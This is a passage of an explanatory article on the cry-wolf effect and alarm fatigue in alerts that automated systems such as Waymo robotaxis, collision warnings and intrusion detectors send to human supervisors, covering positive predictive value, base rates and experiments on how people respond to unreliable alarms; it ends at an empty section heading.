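# Cry-wolf effects and alarm fatigue in alerts about automation reliability

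## What reliability alerts are and how false alarms weaken them

A reliability alert is a message in which an automated system warns the person overseeing it that its own output or control may be wrong or is near its limits. When most of these alerts are unnecessary, people start responding late or not at all. Psychologists call the learned part of this decline the cry-wolf effect. Hospital staff use a looser term, alarm fatigue, for any loss of responsiveness under many alerts, whatever the cause. Most of the research is on alarms about the outside world, such as a patient's heart rhythm or an approaching tornado, so applying it to systems that report on themselves requires some inference.

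The robotaxi company Waymo depends on alerts of this kind. When its driving software meets a scene it cannot interpret with confidence, such as a row of traffic cones that might close either of two lanes, it sends a question to a human agent, who can view live camera feeds, rewind them and reply. Meanwhile the software keeps processing new information, and according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) it resolves the "vast majority" of these situations without assistance. The agents do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

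On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and the traffic signals went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. In some cases, though, the software also asked an agent for confirmation, and the car waited for the answer. From about 5 pm, requests ran far above their usual volume and replies slowed, according to Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (2026). Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service just before 6 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Not all involved dark signals, and in over 96% of them the car drove on by itself.

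Nobody knows how many of those cars needed a human. Waymo notes in the same filing that, without expert review of each stop, it cannot always determine whether the agent's help was necessary. This difficulty is inherent in reliability alerts. People can check a smoke alarm by looking for a fire, but once an agent has told a car to proceed, no one can observe what the car would have done alone. Outsiders know even less, because Waymo and several other developers refused to tell a Senate inquiry how often their remote staff step in, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

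Other machines produce the same kind of alert. A partly automated car issues a takeover request, which calls for the driver to resume control. A cockpit display shows a sensor-disagreement warning when two instruments that should match, such as airspeed sensors, give different readings, because the autopilot may then be using bad data. A program that classifies X-rays or documents can attach a low-confidence flag to the outputs most likely to be wrong. An AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task over many steps, can stop and request a human decision before it deletes files or spends money. The person who receives the alert is the supervisor, who oversees the automated system and can check, correct or take over from it. Waymo's human agents are supervisors in a limited sense, since the software can reject their advice.

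### Four outcomes and a threshold

An alert is meant to signal a condition that the supervisor cannot see directly. The condition is either present or absent, and the alert either sounds or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Machine wrong or near its limits | Machine coping |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sounds | Hit | False alert |
| Alert silent | Miss | Correct silence |

The table scores only the alert, and a hit can still be followed by a bad outcome. In Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children and prompted a remote agent to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives no cause for the agent's error in its preliminary account,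 *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), so the incident is not evidence of alarm fatigue. It does show that the person and the machine together can still fail after a well-timed request.

Detectors usually produce a quantity, such as the gap between two airspeed readings or a classifier's estimate that its answer is right, and a designer chooses the threshold at which that quantity triggers the alert. If a sensor-disagreement warning sounds at a gap of 5 knots, it will catch a failing sensor early but also sound during harmless fluctuations. At 20 knots, it will give fewer false alarms but miss more slow failures. A threshold is called liberal if weak evidence triggers the alert and conservative if only strong evidence does. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the designer needs a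 detector whose readings differ more between working and failing automation.

Engineers usually describe a detector by the columns of the table, which give the share of real failures it catches and the share of harmless cases that set it off. The supervisor's experience corresponds to the rows, which give two other values. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true, or hits divided by hits plus false alerts. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silent cases in which nothing was wrong, or correct silences divided by correct silences plus misses. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that people who work with an alarm can learn these two values more or less accurately from experience, but not the column rates. A detector with excellent column rates can still have a low PPV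 where real failures are rare, because the PPV depends on the base rate, which is how often the condition occurs.

The terms compliance and reliance come from Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance, the behaviour that corresponds to PPV, is taking the action an alert calls for when it sounds. Reliance, which corresponds to NPV, is leaving the system alone while the alert is silent.

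Meyer expected false alerts to erode compliance and misses to erode reliance. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes an online experiment on seasonal weather forecasts that fits this expectation. Participants spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. Those whose forecasts were prone to false alarms bought less protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts were prone to misses bought more, whether or not a warning came, because they had stopped trusting the reassuring forecasts. Other experiments have found compliance and reliance less separable, with false alarms reducing both. People also don't always discount unreliable warnings enough. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* reports an earlier experiment that had already suggested the distinction between compliance and reliance. Its student participants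 kept responding to warnings that carried no information until the end of the experiment.

### Why designers choose liberal thresholds

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces to the fail-safe approach, in which designers set alarms to sound at the slightest deviation so that they miss as few critical events as possible. Under this approach, most alarms turn out to be false.

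A designer who expects to be blamed for misses but never to hear about false alerts will also set the threshold low, even without carefully estimating how much harm each error does. A miss can lead to an accident and an investigation, with a log showing that the reading was just under the threshold somebody chose. A false alert takes a few seconds of a supervisor's time, and usually nobody files a report about it.

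Waymo says it set up its protocol for confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. It says the protocol worked in smaller outages and is now being adjusted to the fleet's present size. When a fleet is small, agents can handle many needless requests. Their workload rises with the number of cars they serve, especially when one event causes many cars to send the same request at once.

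The fail-safe approach is reasonable when a miss could kill someone and a check takes ten seconds, even if it leads to many needless checks. But it assumes that the supervisor will treat the five-hundredth alert as they treated the first. If they have started to ignore alerts by then, the detector can correctly flag a failure that the supervisor still misses, and lowering the threshold may have added very little safety.

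### Three processes behind alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is a widely used but poorly defined term. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that a significant portion of them described it only loosely or did not define it. Their own working definition combines sensory overload, emotional strain and gradual desensitization, and they include distrust among the causes. Researchers mostly measure alarm fatigue with questionnaires. A hospital may learn from a high score that it has a problem, but not whether nurses disbelieve the alarms, have stopped noticing them, or cannot get to them in time, which are problems that need different fixes.

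In the strict sense, the cry-wolf effect is disbelief in warnings after false alarms. Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist of stress at the University of Haifa, provided experimental evidence for it in *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). He threatened participants with a painful shock, then cancelled it, and found that every false alarm reduced the warning system's credibility. He had used the threat of shock before. In 1971, he and Hess made 96 people wait six minutes for an unavoidable shock and used heart rate to gauge their fear. For the false-alarm work, Breznitz chose intense threats so that personality differences would matter less. This helps establish that the effect exists, but it is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in someone answering routine queries at a desk.

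If supervisors ignore alerts because they don't believe them, their responses should depend on the share of past alerts that were true (the positive predictive value, or PPV). Responses should recover once the alerts become more accurate and supervisors have had time to notice. They should also differ by source, so a nurse may ignore one monitor and hurry to another. The remedy is to raise the PPV or give supervisors a quick way to check whether an alert is true, since a louder tone will not make them believe it.

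Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, yet *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents of the southeastern states took protective action. One explanation is that residents had little idea what the ratio was, since their estimates did not correlate with the true figures. A supervisor who handles dozens of alerts in a shift has far more chances to learn it. But residents' ignorance of the ratio does not fully explain the finding, because those who believed it was higher were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. However, an older study that Nautilus cites linked high regional false-alarm rates to more tornado deaths and injuries.

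Habituation is a different thing: the response to a repeated stimulus fades whether or not the stimulus carries true information. A story from the town of Carnation, in Washington State, helps to separate it from disbelief. The siren that warns of a dam failure there has gone off falsely eight times in four years. One resident told Nautilus that another siren would probably still bring a rush of panic, but that she would wait to find out whether it was real. Her fear had not worn off, though her belief had. The reverse appears in interviews with 27 intensive-care nurses in southwest China by Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*. One nurse described becoming "immune to the alarm sounds", still hearing them but less alert to them than before. (Zhu and colleagues file this remark under overload, which gives some idea of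 how tangled the vocabulary is.)

Pure habituation should therefore appear even with an alarm that is always right, and changing the alarm's look or sound should partly reverse it. The remedies are to retire old alerts or vary their presentation, and a better PPV would do little. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tracked 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six newly introduced reminders in an electronic health record and did not find the expected decline. They cite another study, of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which responses fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. That decline may not have been habituation either, since the doctors may have been learning that the alerts were seldom useful.

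Overload occurs when alerts arrive faster than people can handle them, even if people still trust and notice the alerts. The San Francisco blackout looks like a case of overload, since nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the agents doubted the requests or had stopped noticing them. Overload should delay true and false alerts alike, worsen as alerts arrive faster, and ease when they slow down. The remedy is more capacity or fewer alerts. Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals.

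The main part of the study by Ancker and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell these processes apart in working life. It covered 112 primary-care clinicians and more than 1.2 million reminders. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a given reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients and visits made no difference. Ancker and colleagues count these findings as support for overload, but repeated reminders are often uninformative, and clinicians who have learned that repeats are worthless would produce the same figures. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more of the reminders, which a simple overload account does not easily explain. The data are observational, so clinicians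 with many reminders may differ from their colleagues in unrecorded ways.

The processes can also reinforce one another. Hospital clinicians in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described reading an alert properly the first time and afterwards simply knowing that it was irrelevant to them. Others clicked through automatically, and one compared the work to whack-a-mole, "getting rid of everything as fast as you can". Someone working at that speed has no time to find out which alerts were true, so their low opinion of the alerts may rest on very little evidence. They might not notice a real improvement in accuracy until the number of alerts falls.

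## Deciding what counts as a false alert and estimating how many there will be

A reliability alert means only that the machine may be wrong, so taken literally it is nearly always true. Before counting false alerts, a designer has to define what makes an alert false, and reasonable definitions can give very different counts.

Suppose a driverless car comes to a row of traffic cones and requests a remote agent's help in finding the open lane. The car's software rates the left lane as most likely to be open, but that lane is closed 50 metres further on. The agent sends the car to the right, where it waits three minutes behind a delivery van. Without an answer, the car would have gone left, met the barrier and merged back, losing one minute.

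| Test of a true alert | Verdict on this alert |
|---|---|
| The machine's output was wrong | True: the left lane was closed |
| The machine would have failed if left alone | False: it would have recovered within a minute |
| The supervisor's action changed the outcome | True, but the change was for the worse |

Even these verdicts depend on details. The second would be reversed if "failed" included any delay, not only a crash or a stranded car.

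The simplest way to judge an alert is to check whether the automation's output was wrong, because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone did next. This works well for a low-confidence flag on an X-ray, where later examinations can often show the right reading. It works less well for a moving car, which can correct many wrong first guesses before they matter. Judging a takeover request by whether the machine would have failed if no one had taken over is closer to the request's purpose, but the answer depends on something that did not happen.

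Judging an alert by whether the supervisor changed the outcome measures joint performance, the combined results of the person and the alert system. This is a sensible way to judge a whole operation but a poor way to judge a detector, because the supervisor's mistakes count against the alert. The school-bus request in Austin would score badly, although it came in time and contained the right question. An alert that the supervisor ignored would count as useless even if the machine then crashed.

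Sometimes the condition that triggers an alert has no sharp boundary. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, give an example from air traffic control, where US rules define a conflict as two aircraft within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A controller may still act on a pair 8 miles apart when many aircraft are climbing and descending, and leave a pair 6 miles apart alone in level cruise. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore rate how strongly each event counts as a signal on a scale from 0 to 1. An alert on an event rated 0.6 scores as 0.6 of a hit and 0.4 of a false alarm. A car in thickening fog is also "near its limits" by degrees, and that information is lost if each alert is logged only as true or false.

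### Alerts that are needless by design

Vagueness is different from uncertainty. Even when a classifier's answer is clearly right or wrong, the detector can only estimate the probability that it is wrong. These estimates are calibrated if they match the frequency of errors, so that 30% of the answers with an estimated 30% chance of being wrong are wrong.

Suppose a hospital wants a person to check every answer that the detector gives a 30% chance of being wrong, because a check takes a minute and an error could delay treatment. Seventy of every hundred checks will find no error. Those seventy alerts are not malfunctions, and better calibration would not remove them. Only a detector that better distinguished wrong answers from right ones could do that, by replacing many of the 30% estimates with some near 0% and others near 100%.

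If a calibrated detector alerts whenever its estimate is 30% or higher, its expected positive predictive value (PPV) is the average estimate among the cases that trigger an alert. If half of those cases are at 30% and half at 60%, the expected PPV is 45%. The expected PPV is therefore at least 30%, but most of the alerts may still be needless.

A single case is weak evidence of whether a detector's estimates are accurate. If a warning gives an answer a 30% chance of being wrong, a supervisor who checks the answer will probably find it sound. It would take dozens of such warnings to tell whether about 30% of the flagged answers are wrong or only 15%.

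### The outcome that nobody sees

All of this assumes that somebody eventually finds out whether the machine was wrong. But when a supervisor responds to a takeover request, or to a question from a Waymo car, the response often makes it impossible to tell. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta, two driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision. Some drivers said they switched the automation off to avoid a possible collision before the car carried out its manoeuvre, which meant they never learned whether it would have collided. They were acting on their own judgement rather than responding to an alert, so intervening can hide misses as well as false alerts.

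The records that remain are biased. Suppose the machine, if left alone, would have failed after 20 of 100 alerts, so that 20% of the alerts are true. The supervisor takes over 60 times and is good at spotting danger, so those 60 cases include 18 of the 20. The machine fails in two of the 40 cases left to it. The log doesn't record what would have happened without the takeovers. An analyst who looks only at the 40 cases with known outcomes will conclude that 5% of alerts are true, while one who counts every takeover as a true alert will conclude that 62% are.

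The supervisor's own experience is biased by the same selection. People who ignore some alerts learn mainly from the ones they ignore, which tend to look harmless, so the alerts seem less accurate to them than they are. People who always take over get almost no evidence about the alerts' accuracy and can keep their initial beliefs. Manzey and colleagues expect people to learn the PPV from experience, which is easier when they find out whether an alert was correct however they respond.

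Engineers can estimate some of the missing outcomes by simulation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. For each takeover by an operator, they fed the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data into the software version it had been running, and computed where it would have gone. If that path overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, they ran a second simulation in which the other person could brake or swerve. Without this step, the simulation might show a car hitting the back of a Waymo car that had slowed for a pedestrian, even though the driver behind would have slowed too.

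In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulated car touched nothing. This is not a false-alert rate, because operators took over on their own initiative, only a tiny fraction of takeovers were for safety reasons, and a car can fail without hitting anything. But the simulations supplied 29 of the paper's 47 contacts, so a record of actual contacts alone would have left out more than half. Schwall and colleagues, who worked at Waymo, call the method "informative, but not definitive". Its results depend on how quickly the simulated drivers react, and it covers only the few seconds after a takeover, beyond which other people's behaviour is much harder to predict.

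### False, nuisance and unnecessary alerts

A nuisance alert is correct by the system's rule but calls for no action from the person who receives it. For example, if two radiologists have already read an X-ray, a low-confidence flag on it is a nuisance even if the machine misread it.

Research on driving also distinguishes unnecessary alarms from false alarms. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee call an alarm unnecessary when the algorithm classifies a situation as hazardous but the driver does not. They reserve "false alarm" for random activations that correspond to no threat and that the driver cannot interpret. Since drivers can misjudge a situation, an alarm that is unnecessary in this sense may still be worth giving.

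The doctoral dissertation *Unnecessary Alarms in Driving* (Kaß, 2019) brings together two field studies, each a year long, of forward-collision alarms, which warn drivers that they are closing in on the vehicle ahead. In the larger study, published in 2016 and covering almost 2,000 drivers, 47% of alarms were unnecessary because one of the two vehicles turned off or changed lanes within four seconds, which ended the conflict. Drivers braked after 19% of these alarms, and only gently. About 19% of all alarms were clearly useful because the vehicle ahead had stopped or was braking, and drivers braked after about four in five of those. In another 31%, the vehicle ahead was merely slower or was accelerating, and Kaß does not firmly classify these alarms as useful or unnecessary.

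General Motors published the earlier study, of 96 drivers, in 2005. It classed 32% of alarms as unnecessary, and another 36% came from roadside objects that were never in the car's path. Kaß calls this second group nuisance alarms, but they fit the definition of a false alert because the reported obstacle was not there. They made up only 2% of alarms in the 2016 study. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different systems, but it suggests that engineers had removed most of the false alerts and that unnecessary ones made up a larger share than before.

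The rule was working as intended when it produced the unnecessary alarms, so a better sensor would not have removed them. The alarm calculates the time to a collision by dividing the distance to the vehicle ahead by the difference in speed, assuming that both vehicles hold their course and speed. Drivers may know that this assumption is wrong, because they are about to pull out to overtake or have realized that the car in front is going to turn. To eliminate these alarms, designers would have to give the system some information about what both drivers intend to do.

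In four driving-simulator experiments, Kaß found that drivers accepted unnecessary alarms less readily than useful ones but did not think worse of the overall system. They reacted moderately at first and less strongly as the alarms recurred. She judges the overall effects to be "rather uncritical". This is less reassuring for reliability alerts than for collision alarms, because drivers can usually see the car that set off a collision alarm, while a radiologist may not know why a program reports low confidence in its reading of an image. Some of the Tesla users whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed said that the automation had switched itself off for no reason they could identify.

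The way researchers count alarms can also inflate the number judged unnecessary. In one field study of lane-departure warnings that Kaß describes, an alarm could be classed as unnecessary if the driver did not steer in response within six seconds. Under that rule, any alarm that a tired or distrustful driver ignored would count as unnecessary even if it was needed, so alarm fatigue would raise the count. The four-second rule in the 2016 study largely avoids this problem because it depends on where the vehicles went.

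### Calculating the share of true alerts

Once designers have chosen a test, they can estimate the PPV from the base rate *b* (how often the machine is wrong), the hit rate *h* (the share of errors that trigger the alert), and the false-alarm rate *f* (the share of error-free cases that trigger it).

PPV = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The numerator is the share of all cases that produce a true alert. The denominator is that share plus the share of all cases that produce a false alert.

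Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong, counting a decision as wrong if its output is incorrect, whether or not harm followed. The alert catches 45 of the 50 errors but also goes off on 5% of the 9,950 correct decisions, or about 498. The supervisor therefore receives about 543 alerts, of which 45, or 8%, are true. Although the detector catches 90% of errors and stays silent on 95% of correct decisions, the supervisor gets about eleven false alerts for every true one.

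The alert is still informative. A decision with an alert is more than sixteen times as likely to be wrong as a decision picked at random, which has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. Of the 9,457 decisions without an alert, only five are wrong, so the negative predictive value (NPV) is 99.95%. Someone who checked only the flagged decisions would find 90% of the errors by reviewing about 5% of the decisions.

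Odds make it easier to see why the PPV is so low. Before any alert, the odds that a decision is wrong are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. An alert multiplies these odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 0.90/0.05, or 18, so the odds become 18 to 199, or about 1 to 11. To be as likely true as false, an alert would have to multiply the original odds by 199. At the same hit rate, this would require the false-alarm rate to fall from 5% to about 0.45%. A stricter threshold would lower the false-alarm rate, but it would also lower the hit rate.

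Because PPV depends on how often errors occur, an alert can also do well in a trial and disappoint in service. A developer who wants to study errors may collect a test set in which half the decisions are wrong. On that set, the same detector would have a PPV of 95%. In their laboratory experiments, Manzey and colleagues varied how often critical events occurred to produce alarms with PPVs ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. As the PPV rose, the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41.

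An average base rate can mislead as well. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions are made in heavy rain and include 30 of the 50 errors. If the hit and false-alarm rates are the same in all weather, 36% of the alerts in rain will be true, but only 4% of the alerts in other weather. The overall figure of 8% applies to neither situation, and supervisors who work in different conditions will form different opinions of the same alert. A designer who can estimate the base rate for each condition will predict these supervisors' experience much better.

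### Why a better machine has a less believable alert

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the base-rate argument for cars. Engineers had built sensitive detectors with low false-alarm rates, they pointed out, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms would represent true collision scenarios. Kaß cites an estimate of 173 crashes for every million times that the vehicle ahead stops on a freeway. Even if an alarm preceded every one of those crashes and went off on just 1% of the other stops, fewer than 2% of alarms would be followed by a crash. (Crashes understate the need for alarms, since drivers prevent many by braking in time. That is the unseen outcome again.)

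For a reliability alert, the base rate is the machine's error rate, which developers work hard to reduce. The following figures use a constant hit rate of 90% and a constant false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Wrong decisions in 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

When developers cut the number of errors from 50 to 10, the supervisor's workload barely changes, falling from 543 alerts to 509. But the number of true alerts falls from 45 to nine, so the alert seems much less reliable. If supervisors stop answering it, the improvement can be lost. A supervisor who answered every alert from the old machine and corrected every flagged error would let five errors through, while one who stopped answering alerts from the new machine would let through all ten.

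The hit and false-alarm rates may change when the machine improves. If the alert relies on the machine's own confidence, and the new version is more confident when it is right, there will be fewer false alerts. To keep the PPV at 8%, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 1%. But the hit rate may drop too, because developers can most easily fix the errors they can recognize, and the detector may also miss the errors that remain. A designer therefore has to measure both rates again after each major update.

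Even when the false-alarm rate is capped, the share of alerts that are true (the PPV) depends on how common the hazard is. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, use microphones to detect vehicles hidden behind buildings at blind junctions, and set the threshold so that false alarms on hazard-free recordings stay within a fixed limit. The PPV of these alerts will still depend on how many hidden vehicles there are.

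### Base rates in computer security

The effect is most extreme in intrusion detection, where software searches a computer network's records for signs of an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated it for a hypothetical small installation with a million log records and two attacks a day. Each attack left traces in ten records, so the base rate was 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be true. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, its PPV would be about 2%.

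The hit rate made much less difference. If the detector with the lower false-alarm rate caught only 70% of attacks, its PPV would fall from 66% to 58%. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would generate more records and attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly.

Axelsson's figures were assumptions, but later researchers measured the problem. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's security team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were linked to successful attacks. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite this percentage as evidence that Axelsson's constraint still holds in practice.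 However, the percentage comes from one centre, whose unusually open network makes attacks hard to tell from legitimate traffic, and from 2020 an automatic system handled some of the alerts without human involvement.

The figure also depends on what counts as a true alert. At least 27% of the alerts concerned real attacks that failed. Another 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, which correctly match a rule but have an innocent explanation. For example, an alert may flag an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps to run older systems. Counting failed attacks as true alerts raises the PPV from 0.01% to at least 27%, and counting every correct match raises it to at least 76%.

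The number of alerts also depends on whether the analyst counts messages or incidents. One break-in in November 2021 set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for repeated attempts to log in to other machines. These could count as 1,100 true alerts or as one. The same choice arises when a car repeats its question until someone answers. Counting messages better measures the load on the supervisor, while counting incidents better measures how often the machine needed help.

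Yang and colleagues found that the centre's network alerts, though numerous, could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

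## How people respond as alerts become less reliable

A supervisor who learns that only 8% of alerts are true could answer all of them, answer some, or stop answering. Psychologists study this choice by giving volunteers a task that keeps them busy, such as steering a cursor or doing sums, and interrupting it with alerts of which a fixed share are true. The volunteers are usually students, who lose points or a little money for mistakes. These experiments show fairly well how behaviour changes with the share of alerts that are true, called the positive predictive value (PPV). They are less useful for predicting the PPV at which a working supervisor will stop answering, because that depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

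### Slower answers and fewer answers

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people responded to warnings during a tracking task. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and rapid responses. People responded quickly when the warnings' positive predictive value (PPV) was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At intermediate PPVs, response times fell into two clusters, one short and one long. According to Manzey and colleagues, quick responses predominated at PPVs of 0.39 and above, and the shift to slow ones came at 0.25, the lowest value in the experiment.

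Getty and colleagues concluded that their participants' strategies were close to optimal for the bonuses and penalties on offer. If the penalty for a late response had been larger, people this sensitive to the rewards should have kept responding quickly at lower PPVs, so 0.39 is not a general safety limit.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% answered all or none, which is called extreme responding. Manzey and colleagues add that these students answered every alarm when 75% were true and none when 25% were.

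Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while a person who matches that rate by answering a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time, because they ignore some true alarms and answer some false ones.

### A simulated chemical plant

The first of the four experiments by Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of PPVs, including the low ones that are common in real workplaces. Its participants had no way to check an alarm before acting. (In the other three experiments they did, and they ignored far fewer alarms.)

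In this experiment, 56 students did quality control for a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected each container of finished product and showed either a green light or a red light with a message that the molecular weight was too high. Students then had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, they had to work out how much of various chemicals to order, which took mental arithmetic. A correct order earned 1.5 points. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether the student had passed a faulty container or reworked a good one. The points counted towards a bonus of up to €8, on top of a basic payment of €7.

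Every student had the same detector, which caught 80% of faulty containers and also went off on 40% of good ones. The experimenters varied only the share of faulty containers, creating five groups with PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each student first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and estimated how accurate the alarm was. The experimenters then told them the true figures, so ignorance of the PPV does not explain their behaviour in the test. The students then completed two test blocks of 100 containers without the buzzer.

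In the second block, students answered about 16% of alarms when the PPV was 0.1 and nearly all of them when it was 0.7 or 0.9. The average response rate rose with the PPV across the three groups with the lowest PPVs, then jumped between 0.5 and 0.7. The averages in those three groups looked like almost perfect probability matching, but few students responded at close to their group's average rate.

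Manzey and colleagues classed students as extreme responders if they answered at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90% of them. The counts in this table are calculated from the totals in the paper and the group sizes implied by its statistical tests.

| PPV | Ignored nearly all alarms | Answered some | Answered nearly all | Average response rate of those who answered some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
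| 0.1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |

At a PPV of 0.3, the eleven students answered roughly 30% of alarms on average, as matching would predict. But five of them ignored nearly all alarms, one answered nearly all, and the other five answered almost half. Across the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or below, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms. Another 16 answered some, usually more than matching would predict. The remaining three answered nearly every alarm, including one student whose alarms were false nine times in ten.

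An alert's average response rate can hide large differences between supervisors. If the rate is 30%, each supervisor might answer about 30% of alerts, or some might answer nearly all of them and others almost none. In the second case, a true alert is very unlikely to be answered when a supervisor who rarely responds is on duty. The first case calls for a better alert or more time to answer it. In the second, it would also help to find out why supervisors respond so differently to the same alert.

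Extreme responding was much more common here than in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, which may be due to how much information people had about each alarm. Manzey and colleagues cite Bliss's later review of his own experiments, in which up to 52% of participants responded in the extreme when they could not check alarms, compared with at most 12% when they could. That review covered only PPVs from 0.5 to 0.75, so it provides little evidence about alarms that are mostly false.

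### When ignoring alerts is the best choice

The students who ignored nearly every alarm had chosen a good strategy under the experiment's scoring rules. With a PPV of 0.1, about five containers in 100 were faulty, and the alarm flagged four of them along with 38 of the 95 good ones. A student who ignored every alarm and trusted every green light would make 95 correct decisions and earn a net 180 points. A student who obeyed every alarm would miss one faulty container and rework 38 good ones, making only 61 correct decisions and earning a net 44 points.

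Ignoring alarms also left more time for the other task. Students in the three groups with lower PPVs completed more chemical orders than those in the groups with PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9.

If a supervisor can't tell true alerts from false ones, the probability that answering an alert is the right decision equals the PPV. When the PPV is below 0.5, ignoring every alert gives the most correct decisions. At a PPV of 0.3, for example, ignoring every alert is right 70% of the time, probability matching (answering a random 30% of alerts) is right 58% of the time, and answering every alert is right 30% of the time.

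The argument changes when the two errors have different costs. Let *M* be the cost of ignoring a true alert and *N* the cost of answering a false one. Ignoring an alert then has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and answering it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *N*. Answering is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *N* / (*M* + *N*)

If a miss and a needless response are equally bad, the break-even PPV is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the break-even PPV falls to 1/21, or just under 5%. An alert with a PPV of 8% would then be worth answering every time. Ignoring 100 such alerts would lead to 8 misses, which are as bad as 160 needless responses, while answering them all would lead to only 92 needless responses. In the chemical plant, obeying the alarm would have been the better policy if letting a faulty container through had been more than about ten times as bad as a needless rework.

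The share of correct decisions is therefore a misleading measure of performance when misses are dangerous. Manzey and colleagues similarly argue that ignoring alarms can be rational in these circumstances, but not with respect to safety.

A supervisor may also have good reasons to ignore alerts that their employer wants answered. Needless checks can put them behind on other work every day, while harm from a miss is rare and may fall mainly on a patient or passenger. Giving supervisors time for the checks changes these incentives, unlike telling them to be more vigilant.

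Calculation does not explain everyone's behaviour, though. Nineteen of the 35 students whose alarms had PPVs of 0.5 or below answered more alarms than they needed to for the best score. (At exactly 0.5, answering and ignoring earned the same, except that answering took time away from the ordering task.) Manzey and colleagues think these students were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether and settled on a compromise. Outside the laboratory, where misses usually have worse consequences, this reluctance would often be sensible.

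### Distrust or calculation

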